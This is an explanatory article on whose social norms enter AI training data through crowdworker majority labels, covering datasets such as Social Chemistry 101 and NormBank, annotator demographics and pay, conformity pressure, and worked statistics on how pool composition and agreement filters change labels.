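# Whose social norms enter AI training data when crowdworker majorities decide what is appropriate

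## What is social-judgment data, and how is a majority label made?

Social-judgment data records whether people consider behaviour in a described situation acceptable, rude, expected or wrong. AI researchers have built large collections of it since about 2020, mostly by paying people online to judge short descriptions of everyday life. They use the collections to teach language models (programs that learn from text to produce text) what people expect of one another, and to test what the models have learned. The people who supply the judgments live in particular countries and do particular jobs, and many datasets keep only the majority's answer. One group's custom can therefore be recorded as a general rule of behaviour.

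Someone who has cried in front of a manager may ask a chatbot whether to apologise. Almost any reply implies a judgment about crying at work, since advice to apologise treats it as a lapse and advice to let it go treats it as normal. Public opinion is divided. In YouGov's 2026 poll *How often do Britons let the tears flow?*, 51% of respondents said that crying at work is at least usually acceptable and 40% said that it usually is not. *Crying at Work*, an article from the Society for Human Resource Management, cites a 2018 poll in which 51% of 16,211 US adults called it unacceptable. These polls show that a majority can be thin on an ordinary question of conduct, but they are weak evidence about how Britain and America differ, because they are eight years apart and worded differently.

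A social norm is a standard of behaviour that the members of a group share. Psychologists distinguish the descriptive norm, which is what people commonly do, from the injunctive norm, which is what they approve or disapprove of. The two can differ, as with crying at work. In the same American polling, about half of Americans disapproved of it, but 57% of a larger sample said they had done it. Estimates of how common it is vary, and YouGov's *Crying poll results* put the share who had cried at their workplace at 35%. A chatbot that tells a user "people do this all the time" and one that tells the user "people will think less of you" could both be right.

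An annotator is a person paid to label text or other data, and a crowdworker is an annotator hired through an online task platform. The annotator pool is everyone whose judgments go into a dataset. When several annotators judge the same item, the researcher can store either a majority label, which is the answer most of them chose, or the label distribution, which records how many annotators chose each answer.

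In the British poll, about 56% of respondents with an opinion (51 out of 91) found crying at work acceptable. If a researcher drew five annotators at random from that population, the chance that at least three would answer "acceptable" is about 61%. In the other 39% of draws, the dataset would record crying at work as unacceptable. With 51 annotators, the chance of matching the population's majority rises to about 81%. More annotators make the label more stable, but a reader who sees only the label still can't tell that about 44% of that population disagrees with it.

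### One rule in Social Chemistry 101

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a much-reused source of such labels, set out to catalogue the norms that people apply to everyday situations. It began with 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 were titles of posts on the Reddit forum r/confessions, and 30,000 came from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users ask strangers to judge their part in a quarrel. Another 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby, and the remaining 30,000 were sentences from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about daily life. The researchers did not use Reddit users' votes on who was in the wrong, so the judgments come from paid annotators alone.

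One story sentence reads "After I finally got better I returned back to work." A crowdworker who saw it wrote this rule of thumb: "It's expected that you'll stay home from work when you are sick."

The instructions heavily shaped that sentence. Annotators had to write one to five rules per situation, explaining the basics of good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old. Each rule had to include an action and a judgment of it, make sense without the original situation, and be general enough to cover other cases. For a situation about not tipping a cashier, the guidelines give "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" as a good answer. This is useful to know in a country where people tip waiters and taxi drivers, but would be odd to spell out where nobody tips. Forbes and colleagues acknowledged this limit, restricting the study to English-speaking cultures in North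 America and citing cheek-kissing as a greeting whose acceptability varies widely. The paper states this restriction, but the rules themselves, by design, don't mention any place.

Forbes and colleagues call each rule a "descriptive" norm, meaning that they record people's judgments without endorsing them. But in psychologists' terms most of the rules are injunctive, because "it is rude to" expresses disapproval and doesn't show how often people do the thing. The sick-day rule could be either, since "it's expected" may be a prediction about what ill people do or a demand on them.

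After the writing came what the researchers call a breakdown. An annotator picked out the action in the rule ("staying home from work when you are sick") and filled in a set of attributes, twelve in all. Some tie the rule to the story, such as which character ought to heed it. Others classify it, for example by moral foundation, a scheme from social psychology that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For most rules one person did this. For 400 rules, fifty people did, and the sick-day rule is among them. Four of the attributes, with the answers in the released data, look like this:

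| Attribute | What the annotator answered | How the fifty split |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgment | How good or bad the rule makes the action out to be | 45 expected/OK, 3 good, 2 very good |
| Anticipated agreement | What portion of people probably agree with the rule | 23 over 90%, 23 about 75–90%, 4 about 50% |
| Cultural pressure | How much pressure the annotator, or people they know, feel about the action | 27 strong pressure for, 18 pressure for, 2 none either way, 3 pressure against |
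| Legality | How legal the action is where the annotator lives | 50 legal |

For social judgment, the instructions told annotators to transcribe the view of whoever wrote the rule and leave their own view aside, so the top row does not show that 45 people out of 50 agreed that staying home is the normal thing to do. Annotators who disagreed could signal it through anticipated agreement, a question about other people's opinions. Of the four questions, only cultural pressure and legality concern the annotator's own surroundings, and on cultural pressure three people reported being pushed towards going to work ill. The record therefore contains one person's rule, other people's reading of it, and their guesses about what the public thinks, but no direct vote on whether the rule is right.

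Social Chemistry 101 has 292,000 rules, about 260,000 of them unique, and 365,000 breakdowns, each of which is one worker's set of answers about a rule. Together these come to more than 4.5 million individual annotations, produced by only 137 crowdworkers, nearly all of them longtime residents of the United States. There are an average of 1.25 breakdowns per rule, so most rules have no majority label, only one author and one rater whose answers later users treat as the norm.

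Majorities appear when researchers turn to the 400 rules with fifty raters. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, used them to score eleven language models on the anticipated-agreement question. They numbered the five options from 0 to 4, took the most frequent human answer as the human position, and measured the model's distance from it:

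distance = | most frequent human answer − model's answer |

When two options tied for the most frequent answer, Galarnyk and colleagues took their mean. For the sick-day rule, 23 annotators chose option 3 and 23 chose option 4, so the human position was recorded as 3.5, an answer that no annotator gave and no model can give. The researchers defend using the most frequent answer by arguing that a norm is a majority consensus, but they concede that this overlooks variation among the annotators.

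### NormBank and the language of expectation

A rule written to stand on its own leaves out the circumstances that made it true. Those circumstances can change people's judgments considerably. In the British poll, 70% of respondents found crying acceptable in a public place, but 51% found it acceptable at work. To address this problem, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, asked annotators to describe circumstances instead of reading a situation and writing a rule. The annotators received a behaviour and a setting, such as asking for a toothbrush at a dentist's office, and described when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected.

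Annotators described when a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected by combining constraints, which they chose from menus or wrote in their own words. These covered the person's role, age or religion, who else is present, the time of day and the country. For example, drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista on shift. Crying in an office might be labelled okay for someone who has just heard of a death in the family and unexpected for someone chairing a meeting. The qualifying test for annotators counted even carrying a gun on an aeroplane as something that can be expected, given the right constraints. GPT-3, an early large language model, generated many of the roles and behaviours, and the annotators supplied the judgments. The resulting dataset contains about 155,000 norms across 129 settings, with an average of 2.63 constraints per norm.

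Ziems and colleagues deliberately avoided moral verdicts because they wanted to record observable social life, and they require anyone who downloads the data to accept that it is not for personal advice. But their neutral labels combine injunctive and descriptive norms. "Expected" covers behaviour that is "required by duty or anticipated with high probability", and "unexpected" covers both what is taboo and what is merely rare. Crying at work, which many people have done and many disapprove of, therefore has no obvious place on the scale.

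The extra context did not bring agreement either. When other annotators checked a sample of the finished entries, a majority judged only 55% of the situations fully correct. Ziems and colleagues trace such disagreements partly to differences in age, profession and worldview. One annotator, probably familiar with the tradition, marked honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal for Cambodians. Another, who did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected. This fits poorly with their claim that the norms in the dataset have an answer that a majority can agree on. In a pool where few people know Cambodia, a majority vote could well delete the correct entry.

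### What the labels are for

Forbes and colleagues collected their rules mainly as training material. They trained existing language models, including GPT-2, to estimate p(r, b | s), the probability of a rule r with attributes b given a situation s, and tested them on situations kept out of the training set. Human judges rated the best model's rules 2.78 for relevance on a scale from 1 to 3. Accuracy in matching the intended attributes varied far more, from 0.28 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The purpose of training on such data is to extend the judgments of a small pool of people to material that none of them has seen, and the researchers did this by generating rules for 50,000 political news headlines. Delphi, a 2021 system that judged described behaviour, was trained partly on the same rules.

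Labels can also serve as the answer key for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Social Chemistry 101 is still used this way. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models picked the moral foundation recorded for the dataset's rules only 30.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and concludes that they struggle with nuanced social expectations. The answer key may partly explain the low score. Of the fifty people who classified the sick-day rule, 42 included care among its foundations. Rules in the dataset usually had only one annotator, and if that person had been one of the other eight, a model answering "care" would be marked wrong.

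In other tests, the old rules define what counts as misconduct. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) examines how GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 respond to norm violations. It takes about 90 situations per moral foundation from Social Chemistry 101, each with a rule that condemns the behaviour. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compares ways of instructing a model to make moral judgments. Its prompts tell the model to answer as "a typical reasonable adult" under "ordinary contemporary norms", without naming a country.

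The most far-reaching use of social-judgment data, reinforcement learning from human feedback, involves no list of norms. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the steps. Annotators rank replies that a model has written, and where several people have ranked the same replies, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority rule. The combined rankings train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate any reply, and the developer uses its scores to adjust the language model so that highly rated replies become more likely. When combining answers, the developer can pass on either a yes or no, or the percentage who said yes. For the British answers on crying, the first would be "acceptable" and the second 56%. Annotators may never see a question about etiquette, but someone who prefers the reply "tell your manager plainly that you were upset" to the reply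 "say nothing and stay composed" has still expressed a norm about emotion and hierarchy. Outsiders can rarely check how contested such choices were, because most of the major papers on the method give no figures for agreement between annotators, according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank date from the period of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and are now largely out of use as training material. But most developers still depend heavily on human ratings to align their models, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), although one major provider also has an AI system give feedback under written principles. In research pipelines such as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a language model replaces human annotators in choosing the better reply.

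## Who labels the data, and who instructs them?

The 137 crowdworkers behind Social Chemistry 101 produced an average of more than 2,100 rules each, if all of them wrote rules. With so few writers, one person's upbringing or working life can influence thousands of entries. In an appendix, Forbes and colleagues report the workers' gender, race, age, education, class and household size, but not their occupation. Some of the rules concern work, such as an example in the guidelines that it is rude to walk away from a boss who is talking. A reader can't tell whether the people who wrote such rules had spent their careers in offices, hospitals or warehouses, or earned their living mainly from online tasks.

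Other research teams report less about their annotators. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether a model can predict ordinary moral judgments. For *Scruples* (2020), Lourie, Le Bras and Choi collected Reddit users' verdicts on 32,000 real-life anecdotes and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a platform for small online tasks, to say which of two actions was less ethical. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır examined the data used to train Delphi and found no demographic information about the annotators of ETHICS or Scruples.

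They did find some for *Moral Stories* (2020), a collection of 12,000 short narratives in which a character keeps or breaks a norm, and the table gives their figures. The last row is about InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the people whose preferences shaped InstructGPT.

| Dataset or model | Annotator pool | What is known about the people |
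|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 137 crowdworkers, 94% of whom had spent ten or more years in the US | 55% women; 89% white, 7% Black; 39% aged 30 to 39; 44% with a bachelor's degree; 47% middle class, 41% working class |
| NormBank | English-speaking MTurk workers located in the US | Political leaning and answers to a moral foundations survey, released with the data |
| ETHICS | English-speaking MTurk workers in the US, Canada and Britain; Reddit users for the longer stories | No demographics reported |
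| Scruples | Reddit users; MTurk workers for the paired actions | No demographics reported |
| Moral Stories | Crowdworkers | 77% white; 56% under 40; 89% with some college education; 44% middle class |
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI | Selected for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful output |

The datasets also borrow from one another. The Moral Stories workers wrote their narratives from norms in Social Chemistry 101. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), 186 MTurk workers wrote rules of thumb about a chatbot's replies and could search Social Chemistry 101's rules for examples. If all three datasets contain the rule that people should stay home when they are ill, this may be because workers reused one crowdworker's sentence rather than because three groups reached the same view independently.

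US MTurk workers resemble the country's population in some ways. In *Demographics of People on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Moss and Litman report 2020 figures from the database of CloudResearch, a company that recruits research participants. About 57% of US workers were women, and 37% were in their thirties. The racial mix was close to the country's, except that African Americans were slightly under-represented. The median household income was between $50,000 and $60,000, one bracket below the national median, and only 5% of workers had household incomes above $150,000, compared with 15% nationally.

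Moss and Litman's figures are six years old and do not cover education or employment. Fraser and colleagues rely on a 2016 study by Levay and colleagues, which found that MTurk samples were younger, poorer, better educated and more liberal than Americans as a whole. It also found a smaller share of non-white people, which is hard to reconcile with Moss and Litman's account. Neither study can establish the demographic makeup of a given dataset's labelers, because researchers select heavily from the people on the platform.

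### Filters, tests and pay

Requesters, the clients who post tasks on MTurk, see almost nothing of the workers except their record on the platform. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 requesters in the United States, 38 doing research and 14 developing commercial products. Many thought of the workforce as "the general public", and one admitted to having "no idea" who did the tasks. Another had exchanged messages with several workers who were doing tasks to supplement their disability benefits, and pictured the rest the same way while knowing that this was probably wrong.

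Most of these requesters then set conditions that excluded much of the general public. Some restricted a task to people from one country because the task concerned that country. One of them, for example, wanted people familiar with American news. Others used country as a substitute for language. One accepted workers only from places where English is a primary language, because they had found no reliable way to check fluency on MTurk. This filter excludes a fluent speaker in Nairobi or Manila but admits anyone who uses a VPN to appear to be in an accepted country. Another asked for native speakers, which excludes immigrants who may have worked in English for decades.

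Requesters also look at a worker's approval rate, the share of past tasks that other clients accepted. The interviewees set the minimum at 95%, 98% or 99% and also required between 50 and 1,000 completed tasks. They seem to have chosen these numbers more from custom than from evidence, and one had copied methods from academic papers. Ziems and colleagues required a 98% approval rate and 100 completed tasks for NormBank. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a dataset in which workers rate how acceptable an action is in a pictured setting, still used these filters, requiring an approval rate above 95% and more than 1,000 completed tasks. It took workers only from the United States and Britain.

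An approval rate measures how well someone has satisfied earlier clients, and a worker who falls below the threshold takes a long time to recover. Someone with 1,000 completed tasks and 30 rejections has a rate of 97% and needs another 500 approved tasks, with no rejections, to get back to 98%. This can happen to workers who have done nothing wrong, because some requesters reject sound work in bulk to keep it without paying. Workers have campaigned against this practice.

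Workers who get through these filters usually face a test. For NormBank, they had to answer five of six questions correctly at the first attempt, then produce three good submissions in a trial round before starting the full task. Forbes and colleagues gave candidates a paid quiz on every guideline and read their sample rules. They then moved successful candidates to a small trial group and checked by hand every rule that group wrote. The people who remain are good at learning a client's categories and have the time to do so. Many of the requesters Rothschild and colleagues interviewed did not pay workers for time spent on screening, which favours people who can afford to work for nothing.

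Pay affects who takes part as well. Eleven of the 52 requesters based it on their own local minimum wage, often $12 an hour, and another eleven chose an amount at random or one that felt right. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) reports that clients strongly prefer European Spanish to Latin American dialects, and that recordings from Spain and its neighbours can pay over three times as much as recordings from Latin America. Mushro works at Sapien AI, a labelling firm, so probably knows what clients order but is not an independent observer. This example is about speech, but if clients bought judgments about manners on the same terms, a "Spanish-language" dataset would lean towards the manners of Spain.

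### From crowdwork to contracted professionals

In its early papers, OpenAI moved from buying labels to managing its own teams of labellers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent their comparisons to Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they hired and trained their own labellers and built a website for them instead of using MTurk. The 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey came from a range of nationalities and educational backgrounds, but were more likely to be white and American. The InstructGPT team managed its roughly 40 contractors more closely, writing detailed instructions for each task and answering questions in a shared chat room.

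By 2026, AI companies were also hiring professionals in large numbers. *Humans in the machine* (2026), from the Turkish news site Bianet, describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI's Outlier, which supply coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to companies including OpenAI and Meta. Some of these workers earn $150 an hour or more. Many, including laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, took the work because the job market was poor. According to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), from the Malaysian newspaper The Star, Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors a total that the company puts at more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

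Annotators chosen for their expertise may still have to make social judgments. A lawyer who rates two drafts of a letter to a difficult client has to judge their tone as well as their legal accuracy. If lawyers expect more bluntness than nurses do, the lawyer's choice will bring that professional norm into the data, even though nobody asked for it.

Worker surveys show a less prosperous workforce. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 US data workers. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, a quarter relied on public assistance, and two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. The union ran the survey with TechEquity, an advocacy group, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Still, a median of $15 is so far below the brokers'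 top rates that those rates can't be typical of the whole workforce. Mushro describes a divided market in which platforms reserve the better-paid tasks for people with credentials or company connections.

Mushro's own survey covers Latin America, where good figures are scarce. It reached 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela, of whom 71.4% had two or more jobs and 68.8% were women. Neither percentage can come from exactly 30 answers, so some respondents probably skipped these questions. Almost all the annotators recruited through MTurk and the survey company Qualtrics were men, so the women came largely through other routes, such as WhatsApp and Signal groups. A researcher who had recruited only on MTurk would have concluded that most Latin American annotators are men.

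Mushro also names Nigeria, India, Vietnam and the Philippines as major centres of annotation, partly on the basis of Sapien AI's records, and cites reports of African workers earning less than $2 an hour to make chatbots safer. But the number of annotators in each country is a poor guide to whose norms enter the data, because much of the work is outlining objects in images, transcribing speech or mapping scenes in three dimensions, which requires no opinion about manners. The paid workers behind the social-judgment datasets in the table came mainly from the United States, as far as the datasets' makers report.

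### Answering as the client would

A label is evidence of an annotator's norms only if the annotator answered for themselves, and some tasks ask them to answer for someone else. In its section on wellbeing, ETHICS asked workers to rank situations from most to least pleasant as "a typical person from the US" would, so a Canadian who followed this instruction was guessing about Americans. Annotators for Social Chemistry 101 were in a similar position when they recorded the judgment of whoever had written a rule.

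Worked examples narrow the range of answers further. In its 2019 project, OpenAI's team gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. But on some tasks, the researchers agreed only about 60% of the time when choosing among four texts. On the disputed comparisons, workers were learning one side of a disagreement as the correct answer.

Training can convey norms to workers, although researchers can reply that most of it concerns the form of an answer. Ziems and colleagues wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 trial submissions, and workers had a complicated interface to learn. In one example from the guidelines for Social Chemistry 101, someone's husband wants to buy his dream boat. The guidelines reject "Boats are expensive" as a rule because it does not judge any behaviour, which leaves workers free to think what they like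 about the husband. But they also list as good answers that it is mean to squash someone's dreams and that people should be open to discussing big purchases with their spouses. Both are norms about marriage, and a worker who studies them to find out what will pass review also learns which attitudes the client finds natural.

Some researchers choose annotators by how well they agree with the research team or with other annotators. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how the InstructGPT team labelled a small set of items and then screened candidates by how closely their answers matched the team's. Lourie and colleagues did something similar for the paired actions in Scruples, using a program that scores a worker's reliability by agreement with other workers. Such a program can give a low score to a thoughtful dissenter as well as a careless worker. The choice is odd because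 one of their main findings is that people disagree about many situations, and they urge other researchers to keep the full distribution of labels.

Rejection puts the same pressure on workers after they have been hired. Some of the requesters Rothschild and colleagues interviewed treated the most common answer as correct and rejected every submission that differed from it. Others compared submissions with answers they had written themselves. Workers whose submissions are rejected usually lose their pay, and their approval rate falls.

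Suppose a requester asks five people whether crying at work is acceptable and pays only those who match the majority. Suppose also that 56% of the population finds it acceptable, as in the British poll. A worker who answers "unacceptable" will be paid if at least two of the other four agree, which has about a 59% chance of happening. Answering "acceptable" raises the worker's chance of payment to about 77%. If opinion were split 80 to 20, the chance would be 18% for the minority answer and 97% for the majority answer. If workers can guess which view is more common, the minority view can disappear from the data without anyone changing their mind.

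Workers have little power to object. Rothschild and colleagues build on several studies by Milagros Miceli and colleagues, which describe a relationship that favours the client. Clients tend to treat annotators as a source of bias rather than as experts on the material, and those who run the work often ignore or silence them. Rothschild and colleagues also cite Kapania and colleagues, who found that the search for consensus can penalise workers with minority opinions or unusual experiences.

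Poor training and time pressure may add to the problem. In the union's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half said the estimate was often too short to do the work accurately. The survey did not examine how these conditions affected their answers on tasks, but a hurried worker with unclear instructions has a reason to choose whatever the client seems to want.

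Researchers can also remove disagreement after the work is done. The ETHICS team had five workers relabel most examples and kept those on which at least four agreed. For the longer stories, it kept only Reddit posts on which at least 95% of the votes went the same way. This was reasonable for the team's purpose, because it wanted clear cases and deliberately avoided divisive topics. But a five-person check is a weak test of consensus. If workers had been asked about crying at work, and their opinions were split as they are in Britain, the question would have had a 39% chance of being kept. In almost a third of the cases where it was kept, the minority's answer would have become the label and appeared nearly unanimous.

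It is harder to establish how much these pressures change the labels. Rothschild and colleagues asked requesters about their methods but did not compare the resulting labels. Their interviewers were mostly graduate students who found participants partly through professional networks, so the sample may not be typical of requesters. OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT give some reason to doubt that screening greatly increases conformity among labellers. The screened labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

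Clients can also pay for something other than agreement. Ziems and colleagues gave NormBank's annotators a bonus for every extra circumstance they added to a norm, which rewarded detail and invention. The annotators' median earnings were $30 an hour. The automatic check for poor work flagged workers whose answers hardly varied and did not penalise those who differed from the majority.

Tests for cultural bias are also harder to interpret when workers feel pressure to answer as a client would. To estimate the influence of culture on ETHICS, the researchers asked ten English-speaking MTurk workers in India to relabel each short example in the commonsense morality test set. The Indian workers' majority label matched the existing label for 93.9% of the examples, and the researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings. The team had already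 removed unclear examples, which may explain most of the agreement. But Indian workers who earn money from American requesters also have practice predicting what Americans will accept, and comparing labels can't show whether they agreed because of that practice or because they share the same norms.

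## When does a majority label hide a disagreement between groups?

A majority label can misrepresent many annotators even if they all answer honestly. The label depends on how many people from each group are in the annotator pool. In an invented example, 70% of people in group A and 20% in group B say it is inappropriate to tell your manager in a meeting that the plan is wrong. The groups could be two countries, professions or generations.

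Let w be group A's share of the pool, and let a and b be the shares of groups A and B who call the act inappropriate. An annotator picked at random calls it inappropriate with probability

p = wa + (1 − w)b

If group A makes up 90% of the pool, p is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.65. Now suppose that five annotators judge the act and the researcher stores the answer that at least three of them gave. The chance that this answer is "inappropriate" is

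P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover the cases in which three, four and five annotators object. The coefficients 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four people out of five. When p is 0.65, P is about 0.76. The table gives the results for other pools, along with the effects of hiring more annotators and of keeping only items on which at least four of five agree.

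| Group A's share of the pool | Share of the pool that objects (p) | Chance of the label "inappropriate", 5 annotators | The same, 51 annotators | Chance that the item survives a four-of-five rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 84% | over 99% | 56% |
| 90% | 65% | 76% | 99% | 48% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 50% | 45% | 41% | 24% | 39% |
| 0% | 20% | 6% | under 1% | 74% |

Opinion within each group is the same in every row, so recruitment alone moves the chance of "inappropriate" from 84% to 6%. With a very large number of annotators, the label depends only on whether p is above or below 0.5. It flips where

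w = (0.5 − b) / (a − b) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

The majority label will therefore be "inappropriate" in a pool that is 65% group A and "appropriate" in one that is 55% group A. The group mix can change the label only when the two groups have opposite majorities. If 90% of group A and 60% of group B objected, the label would be "inappropriate" for any mix, and it would not show the 30-point gap between the groups.

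### More annotators and stricter agreement

When group A makes up 90% of the pool, increasing the number of annotators from five to 51 raises the chance that the majority label is "inappropriate" from 76% to 99%. The label becomes more certain but no more representative, because the extra annotators come from the same pool and group B still has a tenth of the votes. Four out of five people in group B still disagree with the label.

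*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar disagreement in a project with far more annotators than the three to five per conversation it describes as typical. In this project, 104 people in the United States, from a range of age and ethnic groups, rated each of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations. The crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations, including 30% that the experts labelled unsafe and the majority labelled safe. A majority of 104 people is a stable measure of that crowd's opinion, but it was a poor guide to the experts' opinion. The comparison doesn't settle who was right. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may have been applying rules that the crowd had not absorbed.

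Filtering for agreement, as the ETHICS team did, also removes contested cases more often than clear ones. Under its four-of-five rule, the item about the manager is kept 48% of the time when group A makes up 90% of the pool, and 39% of the time when the groups are equal. An item about an act that 95% of workers condemn is kept 98% of the time. Suppose a dataset starts with 900 such clear cases and 100 cases like the one about the manager, with group A at 90% of the pool. After filtering, contested cases fall from 10% of the dataset to about 5%.

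The rule also undermines efforts to recruit more widely. It keeps the item 74% of the time when the pool is drawn only from group B, nearly always with the label "appropriate", but usually discards it when the pool is evenly mixed. A researcher who pays for a diverse pool therefore deletes many of the items on which the diversity made a difference. Anyone who later compares the two groups using the filtered dataset will find that they mostly agree.

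### Separating group differences from personal ones

Keeping the full label distribution shows how much annotators disagree, but not whether the disagreement is between groups. A 65 to 35 split could come from a pool that is 90% group A, with opposite majorities in the two groups. The same split could also come from two groups that are each divided 65 to 35, in which case the disagreement is between individuals and unrelated to group membership. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know which group each answer came from and have enough answers from each group.

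Few public datasets make this possible for countries. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for collections of safety ratings, which are judgments of whether text or images are harmful, hateful or offensive. They followed citations from well-known papers and searched the main AI conferences for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety". Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight reported each rater's demographics and country. Many of the candidates were presumably not collections of human ratings at all, so these figures don't give the rate at which datasets report country. Still, the evidence on national differences in safety ratings comes from very few projects.

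Saakyan and colleagues assigned each rater to a cultural zone, a group of countries with similar answers on the World Values Survey, an international survey of what people consider important. The zones reflect history and religion as well as geography, so the Philippines is in the Latin American zone. When possible, the researchers chose the zone by the country where a rater was born or had lived longest, because a recent migrant may not have taken on local values.

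They then used a multilevel model, a type of regression that separates differences between raters from differences between the things they rate. For ratings on a numerical scale, the basic version is

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here Hᵢⱼ is the rating person i gives to item j, and β₀ is the overall average. The term uᵢ is how much harsher or more lenient that person is than other raters, vⱼ is how much worse that item is than others, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. The researchers then added a term for the rater's cultural zone. If people from one zone tend to be harsher, the zone term accounts for some of what had looked like personal harshness, and the variance of u shrinks. The size of this drop indicates how much of the difference between raters is associated with their zone.

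Adding the rater's zone improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets and reduced the variance between raters by 5.08% on average. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced it by 5.25%. The zone's effect ranged from 0.4% for a hate-speech dataset to 18.4% for one about stereotypes in AI-generated pictures. After the researchers accounted for demographics, zones still improved the fit in six datasets and reduced the variance by 4.64% on average. One of the two exceptions had 97% of its raters in a single zone, so it could hardly have shown a difference between zones.

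Most of the variation between individuals remains after a reduction of about 5%, which counts against treating culture as the main source of disagreement. But the model's zone term measures only whether people from a zone are harsher on average across all items. Suppose one group objects to correcting a manager and accepts crying at work, while another does the reverse. Both groups would be equally harsh on average, so the zone term would be zero, but they would produce opposite labels for both acts. The 5% figure therefore doesn't show how many labels would change if researchers recruited elsewhere.

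### How many labels would change?

Saakyan and colleagues also examined the items one at a time. They sorted countries into four quadrants using the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which give more weight to tolerance and personal choice. For each item and quadrant, they estimated H, the probability that more than half of the people in that quadrant would call the item unsafe. The estimate starts from the assumption that every possible share is equally likely and then updates on the votes. The sensitivity score for a quadrant is

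S = H × (1 − H) for each of the other quadrants, all multiplied together

A score above 0.5 means that this quadrant would probably call the item unsafe while all the others would call it safe. An item counts as culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant scores above 0.5. A researcher who recruited nobody from that quadrant would probably record the item as safe.

One such item was an online comment that began "Disgusting!" and complained about how slowly the Roman Catholic Church was wising up. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries called it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. H is about 0.98 for the traditional group and about 0.002 for the secular group. With only these two groups, the traditional group's score is 0.98 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

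About 10% of items were culturally sensitive in the datasets that allowed the comparison. The share was between 10.9% and 13.9% in the four datasets with the most usable items, and 3% in one about how upsetting people found harmful topics. Objections came from secular as well as traditional societies. Of 4,453 comments in one dataset, 126 were considered unsafe only by people in the secular, self-expressive quadrant, and 289 only by people in the quadrant with traditional and survival values.

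Chance probably accounts for some of the 10%. The method requires only three votes from a quadrant. If two of three people in one quadrant call an item unsafe and none of three in another do, the item scores 0.64, which is above the 0.5 threshold for cultural sensitivity. Even if a third of the people in both quadrants would call an item unsafe, random samples of three from each would make it look culturally sensitive about 19% of the time. Such accidents are rarer in most of the datasets, which had many more votes per item. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of sensitive items fell to about 3%.

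The method also misses some disagreements. It counts an item only when exactly one quadrant finds it unsafe, so it leaves out items that split the quadrants two against two and items that only one quadrant finds safe. This choice makes sense for safety, where the researchers were most worried about overlooking harm. For manners, wrongly labeling an act rude is as much a mistake as wrongly labeling it polite, so a count of wrong etiquette labels would have to include both.

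*D3CODE* (2024), the largest of the eight datasets, shows how labels can change from region to region. Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were. At least three people from each region rated every comment. One comment asked whether Americans' growing support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. The majority found it offensive in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian cultural sphere, but not in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa or the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). A researcher who hired only Americans and Canadians would therefore have recorded the opposite label from one who hired only Western Europeans.

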